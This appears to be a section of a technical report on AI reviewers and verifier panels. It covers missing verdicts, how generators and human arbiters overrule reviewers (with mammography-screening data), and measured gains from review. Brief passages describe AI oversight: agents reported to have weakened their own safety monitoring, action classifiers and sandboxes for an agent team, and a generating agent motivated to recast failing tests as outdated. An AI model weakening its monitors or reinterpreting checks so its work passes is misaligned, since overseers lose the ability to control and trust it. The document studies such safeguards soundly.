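Requiring unanimity and failing closed (counting a missing verdict as a rejection) are both cautious rules, but together they can block a lot of good work. If each of three reviewers independently loses 1% of its verdicts, the panel rejects about 3% of the work that all three would have passed. If each loses 24%, the panel rejects about 56%, while majority voting would reject about 15%.

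When a verdict is missing, a retry should change something about the request, for example by raising the length limit, asking for less reasoning or enforcing a format. Gemini's failures in Ayyagari's study were clustered. Most items had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, while one had none. Repeating the same request would therefore often fail again. If each attempt instead failed independently 24% of the time, a second try would leave only about 6% of verdicts missing.

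A reviewer that deliberately abstains needs different treatment, because it usually lacks evidence. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested a model that could accept, reject or defer when checking an agent's work before the agent continued. When the model judged long stretches of retail tasks, treating every deferral as a rejection would have stopped 61% of the sound stretches but only 38% of the bad ones. The orchestrator should instead give the reviewer the missing file or test log, or a shorter piece of work to judge.

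If none of this produces a verdict, a person has to decide. Claude Code falls back to manual approval when its classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session. But people are less reliable if they get too many requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and slipped one dangerous command into the approval requests each of them saw. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and among those who had already seen 50 or more requests, only about 5% did. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may take more care in real work. Still, an orchestrator should send people few cases and tell them plainly that no review has taken place.

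### Keeping the outcomes apart

The orchestrator needs the reason a verdict is missing to choose the right response. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system wrongly returned "not enough information". The judge declined to decide in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached a decision that a software rule overrode. More evidence might help with the first group, while the second needs a better rule, but the final label doesn't distinguish between them.

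*Agent-as-a-Verifier* keeps such cases apart from the start. It breaks a task into requirements and gives each check one of four outcomes:

- **Holds:** the check ran and the work meets the requirement.
- **Refuted:** conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks the requirement.
- **Unavailable:** nobody can run the check in the saved copy of the agent's environment.
- **Failed:** the check, or the review of its evidence, did not finish.

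These outcomes determine the verdict on the finished work. The work is REFUTED if any essential requirement is refuted. If every check holds, it is VERIFIED, or SUPPORTED if some of the evidence is limited. If some checks are unavailable and the rest hold, it is PARTIAL. A failed check leaves the work UNVERIFIED unless another check has refuted it. When a model's output doesn't fit the required format, the system retries once and then records a failure. If the model that audits the evidence crashes, the software stores a value that is neither "yes" nor "no", so later code can't treat it as a pass.

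These labels don't supply the missing evidence. In two of the 36 tasks where the system had to choose between good and bad attempts, it could not run the decisive checks. In at least one of them, this was because the check needed an image model that would not run in the test environment. Every attempt at those two tasks came out UNVERIFIED, which was accurate but gave the system little basis for choosing.

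A rejection needs evidence too. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial agents, rejects a claim only when a deterministic check proves a violation. If a less reliable check, such as a trained model, reports a problem, the system abstains. It also abstains when a required check can't finish, even if all the others pass.

The generator should also know what kind of outcome it received. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a reviewer in its coding agent Codex, says that the software reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The proof-search system passed every reviewer's reasons back to the prover, but in eight cases the reason was "Claude returned no parsed output", which doesn't help the prover repair a proof.

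A missing verdict can be even harder to notice when verdicts are scores instead of labels. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combines five detectors of AI-generated images, where a score of 0 means complete confidence that an image is real, so a detector that crashes must return nothing instead of 0. A bug once made a verdict from two detectors look like a consensus of five. The system now names the detectors that failed and reports an error if all five did. If one to four fail, it still gives a probability with a warning, but nobody has tuned it for those cases. Similarly, in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), the software replaced a model's failed reply with that model's previous estimate, which makes a failure look like an unchanged estimate. The study excluded or replaced the worst affected trials, and a production system would need a similar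 safeguard.

### Counting the missing verdicts

A reviewer's accuracy means little unless readers also know its coverage, the share of items it judged. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes the standard approach for any system that may decline to answer, which is to report coverage alongside the error rate on the cases the system accepts.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) shows how far apart two scores can be when unreadable answers are counted differently. The researchers trained models to review code without running it. Their smallest model, when trained only on examples collected in advance, gave a readable answer just 43% of the time. In one test, it had to pick the only fully correct program from a short list, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. On the hardest lists, it was right 23% of the time, worse than the 32% expected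 from guessing. In another test, it had to compare programs in pairs, and unreadable answers in effect counted as ties. On the same lists, it had the best ranking score of the methods compared at its size. The researchers attribute this ranking score to noise, since it rested on the few comparisons the model completed.

Counting every missing verdict as wrong prevents this. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, does so, and also measures how often a model gives a firm answer when it should have abstained and how often it abstains when the record supports an answer. A team needs both figures, because a reviewer that always abstained would never give a wrong verdict.

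Comparing reviewers is also difficult because each may have skipped different items. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore repeats its comparisons using only the items every judge answered. It also records how often a harmless change in wording makes a judge refuse, which accuracy figures would not show.

In production, the dashboard should show missing verdicts for each reviewer separately and by cause: length limit, unreadable text, timeout, service error, refusal or lack of evidence. In the proof-search study, an average across three reviewers would have shown 28% of verdicts missing, while Claude's rate was 83%. The system should also stop or raise an alarm when the rate gets too high. Ayyagari's software aborted a run if more than 1% of verdicts were unreadable.

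Some faults don't produce missing verdicts. Aamir and Bin Adil's parser returned a valid label every time, and the only sign of the fault was that the label was never "incorrect". A reviewer that never passes or never fails anything is equally suspect. A team can test for both by occasionally submitting one piece of work that is certainly right and one that is certainly wrong. A short, correct proof of a known theorem would probably have exposed the fault in the proof-search panel before the researchers had spent much of their $5,694.

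## Who can overrule the reviewer, and how often does it happen?

An arbiter may dismiss a reviewer's objection, or the generator may ignore it, even when the objection is passed on unchanged. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists dismissed about three quarters of the concerns that only one reader had raised, and few of the women whose concerns were dismissed turned out to have cancer. In a large test of AI systems on mathematics problems, systems with one common design kept the same answer after two thirds of the reviewer's useful criticisms.

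### What screening panels dismiss

In Norway, two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss whether to recall the woman, and a third radiologist joins them if they can't agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 women screened this way.

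The radiologists discussed 50,022 of the women's cases, about one in ten, and dismissed 30,242 of them. They dismissed 75% of the cases in which only one reader had raised a concern and 23% of those in which both had.

Of the women whose cases they dismissed, 117 had an interval cancer within two years, and another 277 had a cancer detected at the next screening. These 394 cancers were about 13% of all the cancers found in those two ways. Some of these tumours would not have been visible yet when the cases were discussed. Women whom neither reader had flagged also developed cancer, at a bit less than half the rate. At that rate, about 160 of the dismissed women would have had cancer anyway, which leaves about 230 cancers that an extra recall might have caught, or roughly one for every 130 dismissals. The true number may be lower, since women whose mammograms look slightly odd may be at higher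 risk for other reasons.

Ignoring every concern that only one reader raised would have been far worse, because such concerns led to 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening (23%). Hofvind, Geller and Skaane (2008), in *Arbitration Cancers in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening Program*, found almost the same share in about a million earlier Norwegian mammograms. In both studies, when one reader's concern was upheld after discussion, the woman had cancer about 8% of the time. The figure was also about 8% in Coventry, England, where a third reader settles disagreements. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, found that 73% of 5,635 arbitrations there ended in dismissal.

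Arbitration appears to dismiss more cancers per recall avoided in the Dutch region that alternated between blinded and non-blinded reading. Klompenhouwer and colleagues' figures imply that, with blinded readers, arbitration would have avoided about 12 recalls per 1,000 women but dismissed 0.7 cancers per 1,000, or about one cancer for every 17 recalls avoided. The Dutch and Norwegian figures aren't directly comparable, because the Dutch cancers were found through recalls, while the Norwegian ones surfaced later. But a real difference is also plausible, because Dutch readers flagged 3.4% of women and Norwegian readers flagged 10%, so the Norwegian panels had many more weak concerns to dismiss.

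The same applies to a code reviewer. An arbiter can safely dismiss most of the reports from a reviewer told to mention anything odd, but dismissing the same share from one told to report only serious bugs would let many real bugs through.

### When AI raises the alarm and a radiologist disagrees

Several screening programmes have tried AI as a reviewer that a human can overrule. The largest study of this kind is PRAIM, which ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" that works after the radiologist has reached a first opinion. If the radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist either changes the assessment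 or rejects the warning.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women, and it showed 2,233 warnings. What happened to them was:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 2,233 |
| Warnings the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after a consensus conference | 541 |
| Women found to have cancer | 204 |

Radiologists therefore rejected slightly more than half of the warnings, and the consensus conferences dismissed about half of the rest. The 204 cancers were 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Of the women recalled after a warning, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in that group.

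Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly overstated, because each mammogram had two readers. If the other reader had already flagged the mammogram, the woman would have gone to the consensus conference without the warning. Some of the 204 cancers may also have been overdiagnosed, since 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS).

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right. If one in 50 marked a real cancer, the radiologists dismissed about 23 cancers. The researchers plan to look for missed cancers in follow-up data after two to three years.

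Radiologists also overruled the software in the other direction, sending 8,032 of the 154,891 mammograms it tagged as normal to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. About one in 400 overruled all-clears led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in five accepted warnings. The radiologists' freedom to disagree benefited those 20 women, but nearly 1,900 others had a recall that found no cancer.

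Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, so women were not assigned to it at random. Some radiologists preferred it for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. The counts of warnings don't depend on that adjustment.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD shows that a panel can treat an objection differently depending on whether a radiologist or an AI system raised it. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed mammograms from 54,991 women, and a panel discussed the flagged mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flagged women whom the panels recalled. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls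 After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* give the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of these two shares.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, if recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
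| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The panels dismissed more than 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The 22% alone doesn't prove they were wrong to do so, because they presumably recalled the most convincing of these cases. But the last column covers every flag, and it shows that a flag from the AI alone was about twice as likely to lead to a detected cancer as a flag from one radiologist alone. This comparison probably understates the AI's advantage, since nobody investigated the women whose mammograms the panels dismissed.

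The panels' decisions in the bottom two rows are harder to defend. Mammograms flagged by one radiologist and the AI yielded about seven times as many cancers as those flagged by two radiologists without the AI, yet the panels recalled a smaller share of the first group. They gave too much weight to agreement between two radiologists and too little to the absence of an AI flag.

A more recent paper, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), looks at individual cancers that AI found and a human then dismissed. AI acted as the first reader. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly marked. The 13 were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. These cases show that a correct warning doesn't always convince an expert, even with the right spot marked. They don't show how often this happens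 in a clinic, because the test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

### Useful criticism that changed nothing

When the generator is also an AI system, it may overrule the reviewer even if nobody decided that it should. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising AI agents on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

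In one pipeline, a planner broke the problem into parts, an executor wrote an answer, and a reviewer either approved it for submission or sent it back with criticism. The executor could read the criticism and still return the same answer.

In the other main design, three agents held a group discussion. They took turns speaking, and once there was a candidate answer, each could approve, reject or revise it. The group could submit an answer only when all three approved.

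After each submission, a separate evaluator reported whether the answer was correct, and the agents could try again a limited number of times. The researchers also tested a single agent, both with one attempt and with retries.

| Design | Correct on first submission | Correct in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
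| Pipeline with a reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Group discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The first column better reflects most real work, where nobody tells the agents whether their answer was right. On the two easiest difficulty levels, neither multi-agent design beat the single agent with retries by more than about two percentage points. On levels six to nine out of ten, the pipeline beat it by about 10 to 16 points and the group by about 14 to 20.

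The group did better than the pipeline even though its criticism was less reliable:

| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |

The second row shows uptake, the factor u in the first section's formula. In one case, the pipeline's reviewer supplied a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. When the pipeline's first answer was wrong, it neglected the criticism 48.8% of the time, tried and failed to fix the answer 40.2% of the time, and fixed it 11.0% of the time. The group neglected criticism about half as often and fixed 25.7% of its wrong answers.

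Uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs, because it was 2.8 times as high in the group while the repair rate was 5.6 times as high. If both rates count the same criticisms, a changed answer was correct about 31% of the time in the group and 15% in the pipeline. The group may have been better at figuring out how to fix an answer after a criticism, perhaps because three agents could work on the correction.

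The two designs also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The group's agents all saw the same discussion, could revise the answer themselves and had to agree before submitting. Part of the 93.5% therefore results from the rules. A group agent that spotted an error could replace the answer, whereas the pipeline's reviewer had to persuade the executor to replace it.

Yang and colleagues tried to raise uptake within the pipeline by requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism. Uptake instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved in the end fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the new instruction by mentioning each criticism without changing its answer.

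The executor solved 86.3% of problems when the reviewer's guidance was put directly into its working context, more than with forced acknowledgement. The researchers take this as a sign that criticism works better when it is harder to bypass. But uptake was only 22.7%, lower than in the original pipeline, which solved slightly fewer problems. A team therefore can't assume that raising uptake will also raise accuracy, or the reverse.

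In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the pipeline again had the more precise reviewer (88.1% against 72.2%) and much lower uptake (9.2% against 74.2%), but the overall ranking of the designs changed. The gap between spotting errors and acting on them appears in two model families, but the group's advantage in accuracy may not carry over to other models.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators still acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases, on average, after another agent had contradicted it.

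### Verdicts the generator can't overrule

The obvious response is to take the decision away from the generator. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is another reason to keep checks where agents can't change them.

*VReAct*, the design by Afoud and Wu that the first section introduced, treats this as a question of architecture. A check counts as verification only if it meets four conditions:

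1. The verdict comes from a component separate from the one that did the work.
2. The verdict is binding, and the generator can't treat it as advice.
3. Each verifier checks one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose.
4. The number of rejections at each level has a limit, after which the system gives no answer and names the level that failed.

The levels are the individual steps, the plan, and the user's request. For the timestamp patch, one verifier might check that a single edit did what the agent intended, another that the edited files work together, and a third that the finished patch fixes the reported bug. If the second check fails, the agent has to rethink the plan but can keep any work that the fault didn't affect.

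A controller, written in ordinary program code, enforces all this. It holds the state of the task, sends work to the verifiers and decides what happens after each verdict. The models supply content when the controller calls them, but they can't move the task past a rejection. Each verifier starts with a gate, which takes almost no compute to run. A model then judges the work only if the gate has passed it and the question needs judgement.

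Afoud and Wu tested part of this design in 47 runs with a small model. Each question required four linked facts, such as finding the continent where someone was born, then the navigator who explored its eastern coast for England, then the navigator's son. Two versions without verification answered no questions, and all their runs continued until they reached a limit on steps or tokens. A version with verification but no planning stage answered eight of ten questions and declined to answer the other two. Gates accounted for eight of the study's nine corrections.

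These results are better evidence about stopping than about accuracy. The researchers had wanted to study answers that were wrong but looked fine, but the versions without verification never got far enough to produce any. The study used only five different questions. The versions with gates also had other controls, such as rules about repeated actions and unreadable output, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement. Adding a planning stage made the verified system worse, possibly because the pilot had no verifier for the plan.

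Anthropic has used binding checks on a much larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 results from an earlier proof.

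Each agent worked in a sealed-off sandbox without internet access and kept its drafts on its own branch of the code. To finish a statement, an agent had to submit its proof to the shared main branch, where a grader checked it. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, and the agents shared notes through a database. They could disagree about a proof there, but arguing could not make an invalid proof pass Lean's checks.

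Separate controls covered the agents' actions as they worked. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The sandboxes connected to the outside only through a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. The grader decided whether the work was right, while the classifier decided whether an action was allowed. Keeping these decisions separate is sensible because a dangerous command is unacceptable even if the resulting proof is correct.

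This layout suits formal proofs better than most other tasks. Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, so nobody needs a way to overrule it. No such program exists for checking whether the timestamp patch does what the customer wanted, and if a model's verdict on that question were binding, its mistakes would be binding too.

### Why overruling is sometimes right

Reviewers sometimes raise false alarms, and if a reviewer has a veto, each false alarm blocks good work. In the first section's example, 100 of the 1,000 patches are bad. A reviewer that flags 90% of the bad patches and 5% of the good ones would flag 135, including 45 good ones. Three such reviewers, each with a veto and making mistakes independently, would block about 14% of the good patches.

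Suppose instead that each flagged patch goes to a second reviewer, equally accurate and independent, whose decision is final. That reviewer releases about 43 of the 45 good patches and also nine of the 90 bad ones, so the number of bad patches that get through rises from 10 to 19. The second review releases nearly five good patches for each additional bad one, which is worthwhile if the patches change the wording of a help page but probably not if they change who can read medical records.

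Overruling the reviewer releases more good patches for each bad one when errors are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 patches were bad, the same arrangement would release about 47 good patches and one bad one. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has breast cancer, which helps explain why screening programmes can overrule so many objections. A team whose coding agent gets one patch in ten wrong shouldn't copy the screening programmes' dismissal rate.

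Yang and colleagues' results show the same trade-off inside a single system. The pipeline that resisted useful criticism also resisted false warnings, keeping 92% of the correct answers that its reviewer had wrongly flagged. Out of 100 warnings, it would repair about four wrong answers and change about one correct one. The group would repair about 18 wrong answers and change about ten correct ones. These estimates assume that every false warning concerned a correct answer, and some of the changed answers might have recovered later. The group still comes out ahead, but because it acts on criticism more readily, it also changes more correct answers, and it would change even more with a less accurate reviewer.

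Sometimes a reviewer also correctly objects that a patch breaks a rule, but the rule is out of date. The timestamp patch fails three tests that relied on the old format. The patch is wrong if those tests describe what customers need, but if they only record how the program used to behave, someone should change the tests. A gate can't distinguish these cases, and the agent that wrote the patch has an obvious reason to prefer the second explanation, so somebody else should decide.

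### Reasons, appeals and retries

A team can let people or agents contest a verdict without letting the generator ignore it. The team can require a recorded reason, send the dispute to a third party, or allow a fixed number of new attempts.

Recording a reason takes little effort, but it doesn't stop a bad decision. In Yang and colleagues' failed experiment, the executor learned nothing from having to acknowledge criticism, and a requirement to explain each override could produce equally empty text. A better rule might require the reason to include something a program or another reviewer can check, such as a test showing that the reported bug doesn't occur. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to better decisions.

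The log is more valuable later, when the team can find out who was right. Eisemann and colleagues can study the rejected warnings only because the software recorded them. Norwegian researchers could count the cancers among dismissed women because the screening programme keeps each reader's score and links it to later diagnoses. A software team could record every overruled objection, with the evidence and who overruled it, and compare the objections with bugs found after release. If several of those bugs match objections from the same reviewer, the team is overruling that reviewer too readily. If none match after many months, the reviewer's objections may not be worth the time they take.

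An appeal to a third party can prevent a bad decision instead of only recording it. In breast screening, an appeal can get humans to consider an AI reviewer's objection that they would otherwise never consider. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how one centre did this in the GEMINI study. Two human readers, and a third if they disagreed, decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against a recall and the AI favoured one, two or three senior readers looked again at the area the AI had marked. The senior readers were told to recall women with subtle changes that might be cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious ones.

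Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, tested a similar procedure, in which AI acts as an extra reader and sends cases back for arbitration. They estimated that it could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading alone, so an appeal can evidently catch some cancers that human readers miss.

Appeals can go wrong, as in ScreenTrustCAD, where panels dismissed AI flags much more readily than human ones. An orchestrator could avoid this by giving the arbiter the objection and the evidence without saying who raised the objection. The arbiter should also have a fresh context and, where possible, come from a different model family than the generator. Appeals need fewer extra reviews than checking everything twice (135 instead of 1,000 in the example above).

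Retries are useful when the reviewer's objection is right and the generator can fix the problem. They are a poor way to settle a disagreement, because a bad patch may eventually pass by chance. *VReAct* limits the number of retries, but when they run out, the system gives no answer, even if the work was good and the reviewer was wrong every time. It would be better to send the dispute to a third party at that point, with all the earlier verdicts attached.

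When work fails a gate, the generator should fix it or ask the rule's owner to change the rule, and the gate should stay closed meanwhile. When a model objects on a matter of judgement, the generator could have one or two attempts to answer and then an appeal. If the work is easy to undo, a person could override the objection immediately and log the reason. If it is hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's records, even a person should need someone else to agree.

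## How much does AI review reduce errors, and at what cost?

Measured reductions in errors from AI review range from almost none to more than 80% on one narrow task. Review works best when the reviewer uses evidence the generator didn't have, such as the result of a test the generator never ran. Models that judged finished code without such evidence barely beat chance. The cost of adding more reviewers of the same kind soon exceeds the benefit, and each agent in a team may check less than it would alone.

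### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of AI review runs the same generator on the same tasks with and without review. It gives both versions the same total amount of computing, because the generator could use the computing that review takes to try again instead. The test also needs correct answers that don't depend on the reviewer, and it has to count the correct work that review spoils as well as the errors it removes.

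Giving each system the same amount of computing is the condition that studies most often fail to meet. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, for example, the pipeline with a reviewer used eight times as many tokens as the single agent with retries. With the same budget, the single agent might have closed some of the gap in accuracy.

The answer key used to judge reviews can also be wrong. One task in a set of command-line problems asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. One agent's program passed the official tests, which checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program broke the task's acceptance condition. A study that used the official tests as its answer key would have counted this correct objection as a false alarm.

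In everyday use there is no answer key, so a software team may count how many review comments its developers act on. This count doesn't measure how many errors the review removed, because developers can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

### Models reviewing finished code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding models 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests by the projects' developers determined whether each change was right, but the models never saw the results. They got 66–84% of the requests right, depending on the model, but on average finished only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, so catching a mistake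 early can prevent others.

The same ten models then each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The table shows five of the reviewers, and its last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

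| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patches were bad, Claude Opus 5.5 would flag 23 bad ones and 70 good ones. GPT-6 Astra would flag 60 bad ones and more than 500 good ones.

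The reviewers wrote and ran their own tests in nearly every review, but even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed its correct counterpart in only 13% of pairs. Each of the three GPT reviewers also accepted more of its own wrong code (68–82%) than of other models' wrong code (37–52%).

These were hard cases, partly because the agent that wrote each wrong version could test it before submitting it as finished, so many of the obvious mistakes were probably gone. The pairs also came only from requests that a model got right on one attempt and wrong on another. Some of those requests may have been ambiguous, because models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests and other models checked them, without any human review. When a request has two reasonable readings, a reviewer can't tell which one the hidden tests require.

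The 53% is therefore probably too low for a typical mix of patches. But a team usually adds a reviewer after its coding agent has finished testing, and the errors left at that point may closely resemble these. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 models on 12 sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, and found that errors by weak models are easier to detect than errors by strong ones. So catch rates measured on an older model's mistakes may be too high for a newer model's.

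### What a correct verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also tested what happens when the verdict is always right. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, the agent got a message that external verification had failed and had one chance to fix the code before the next request. This removes the problem of detection, so the result depends mostly on r in the first section's formula, the share of errors that end up fixed.

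With this message, the agents finished 59% of the chains instead of 51%. More than half of the mistakes remained after the repair attempt. The repairs also broke some tests that had previously passed, and the share of chains where this happened rose by three to nine percentage points.

Telling the agent which tests had failed worked much better than repeating that something was wrong. The table gives the share of mistakes repaired.

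| Generator | Conversation | "Failed", once | "Failed", up to four times | Failing tests named, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Continued | 30.0% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Continued | 29.5% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fresh | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Fresh | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

When the agent continued the conversation in which it had written the code, telling it once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only "failed". In fresh conversations, even four rounds of "failed" helped much less than naming the tests once. However, agents that knew which tests had failed changed more of the code, so they more often made a passing test fail (in about 12% of repair attempts, compared with 5–7% otherwise).

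False alarms did fairly little harm in another experiment, where the software rejected some correct submissions at random. When it rejected one in ten, GPT-5.6 finished 58% of 100 chains, compared with 60% under perfect verdicts and 44% with no verdicts. When it rejected half, GPT-5.6 finished 47% and spent a third of its model calls on unnecessary repairs. The agents broke correct work after fewer than 2% of the false alarms, or 3.5–11.4% when each repair began in a fresh conversation. The first section's example assumed 20%, which looks too pessimistic for code. But as a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct code, a higher rate than any of these tests used, and missed 40% of the wrong code.

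### Checks that produce evidence

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, the design in which models propose checks and program code computes the verdict, has two sets of results. The first uses five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. For 36 of the tasks, some attempts were right and others were wrong, so the reviewer's choice mattered. The system picked a correct attempt for 30 of these 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a scoring method that used the same model but only read the record of each attempt. That method gave 139 of its 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its choice.

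The comparison may favour the evidence-based system because its few broad verdicts produce more ties than a numerical score does, and a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place was correct. The system's six mistakes also show the limits of relying on evidence. In two, it accepted a bad attempt because its checks relied on something the agent itself had produced. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

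In the second set, the system checked an agent's claims while the agent was still working and returned a counterexample when one failed.

| Tasks | Total | Solved alone | Solved with checks | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

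Across the three sets, failures fell from 41 to 20. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of the gains and losses are due to luck, but chance alone would rarely produce 30 gains and nine losses. In one mathematics problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about a quadrillionth, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The system used algebra to prove the answer wrong, and the agent then corrected it.

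The checks made the work take about ten times as long, and the researchers did not give the unaided agent the same extra time. On the mathematics and command-line tasks, the software also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without an approved answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working longer rather than from the evidence.

### Do more reviewers help?

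If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if none of them can detect 10% of errors, and each independently misses about 11% of the rest, each still misses 20% overall, while all three together miss about 10.1%. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that figure.

The share of accepted work that is still wrong is

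pm / (1 − p + pm)

where p is the generator's error rate and m is the share of errors that every reviewer misses. (This assumes that no reviewer rejects correct work.) If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, three independent reviewers would leave about 0.09% of the accepted work wrong. With the shared blind spot, the figure is 1.1%, however many reviewers the team adds.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows how m changes with the number of checks. More convincing errors are more likely to get past the first check, so the errors that reach the second check are harder to catch on average, and those that reach the third are harder still.

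In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong after five checks and 1.8% after ten. These numbers come from a mathematical model and simulated data.

Extra checks can make the accepted work worse. Suppose a reviewer occasionally objects to almost any correct answer but almost never objects to certain wrong ones. After enough checks, most correct answers will have failed at least once, while those wrong ones will keep passing. Han shows that this can happen even when the reviewer is, on average, more than twice as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

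In real reviews, a second round can add many more false alarms than it catches errors. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 pieces of work as in the fresh-session experiment. On average, one review found 2.64 of the five planted errors in each piece and raised 5.23 false alarms, meaning reported problems that matched no planted error. A second round, in which the reviewer could also see its earlier questions and the author's answers, raised these figures to 3.03 and 8.47. A fresh second review found slightly more of the errors but raised even more false alarms.

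Song's scoring makes the second round look somewhat worse than it was. It penalized repeated reports of the same error, although software could merge them. It also counted every reported problem that hadn't been planted as a false alarm, although some may have been real. But even without the penalty for repeats, a single review had the best balance between errors found and false alarms. Song thinks a reviewer that has to report something new will invent problems once it runs out of real ones.

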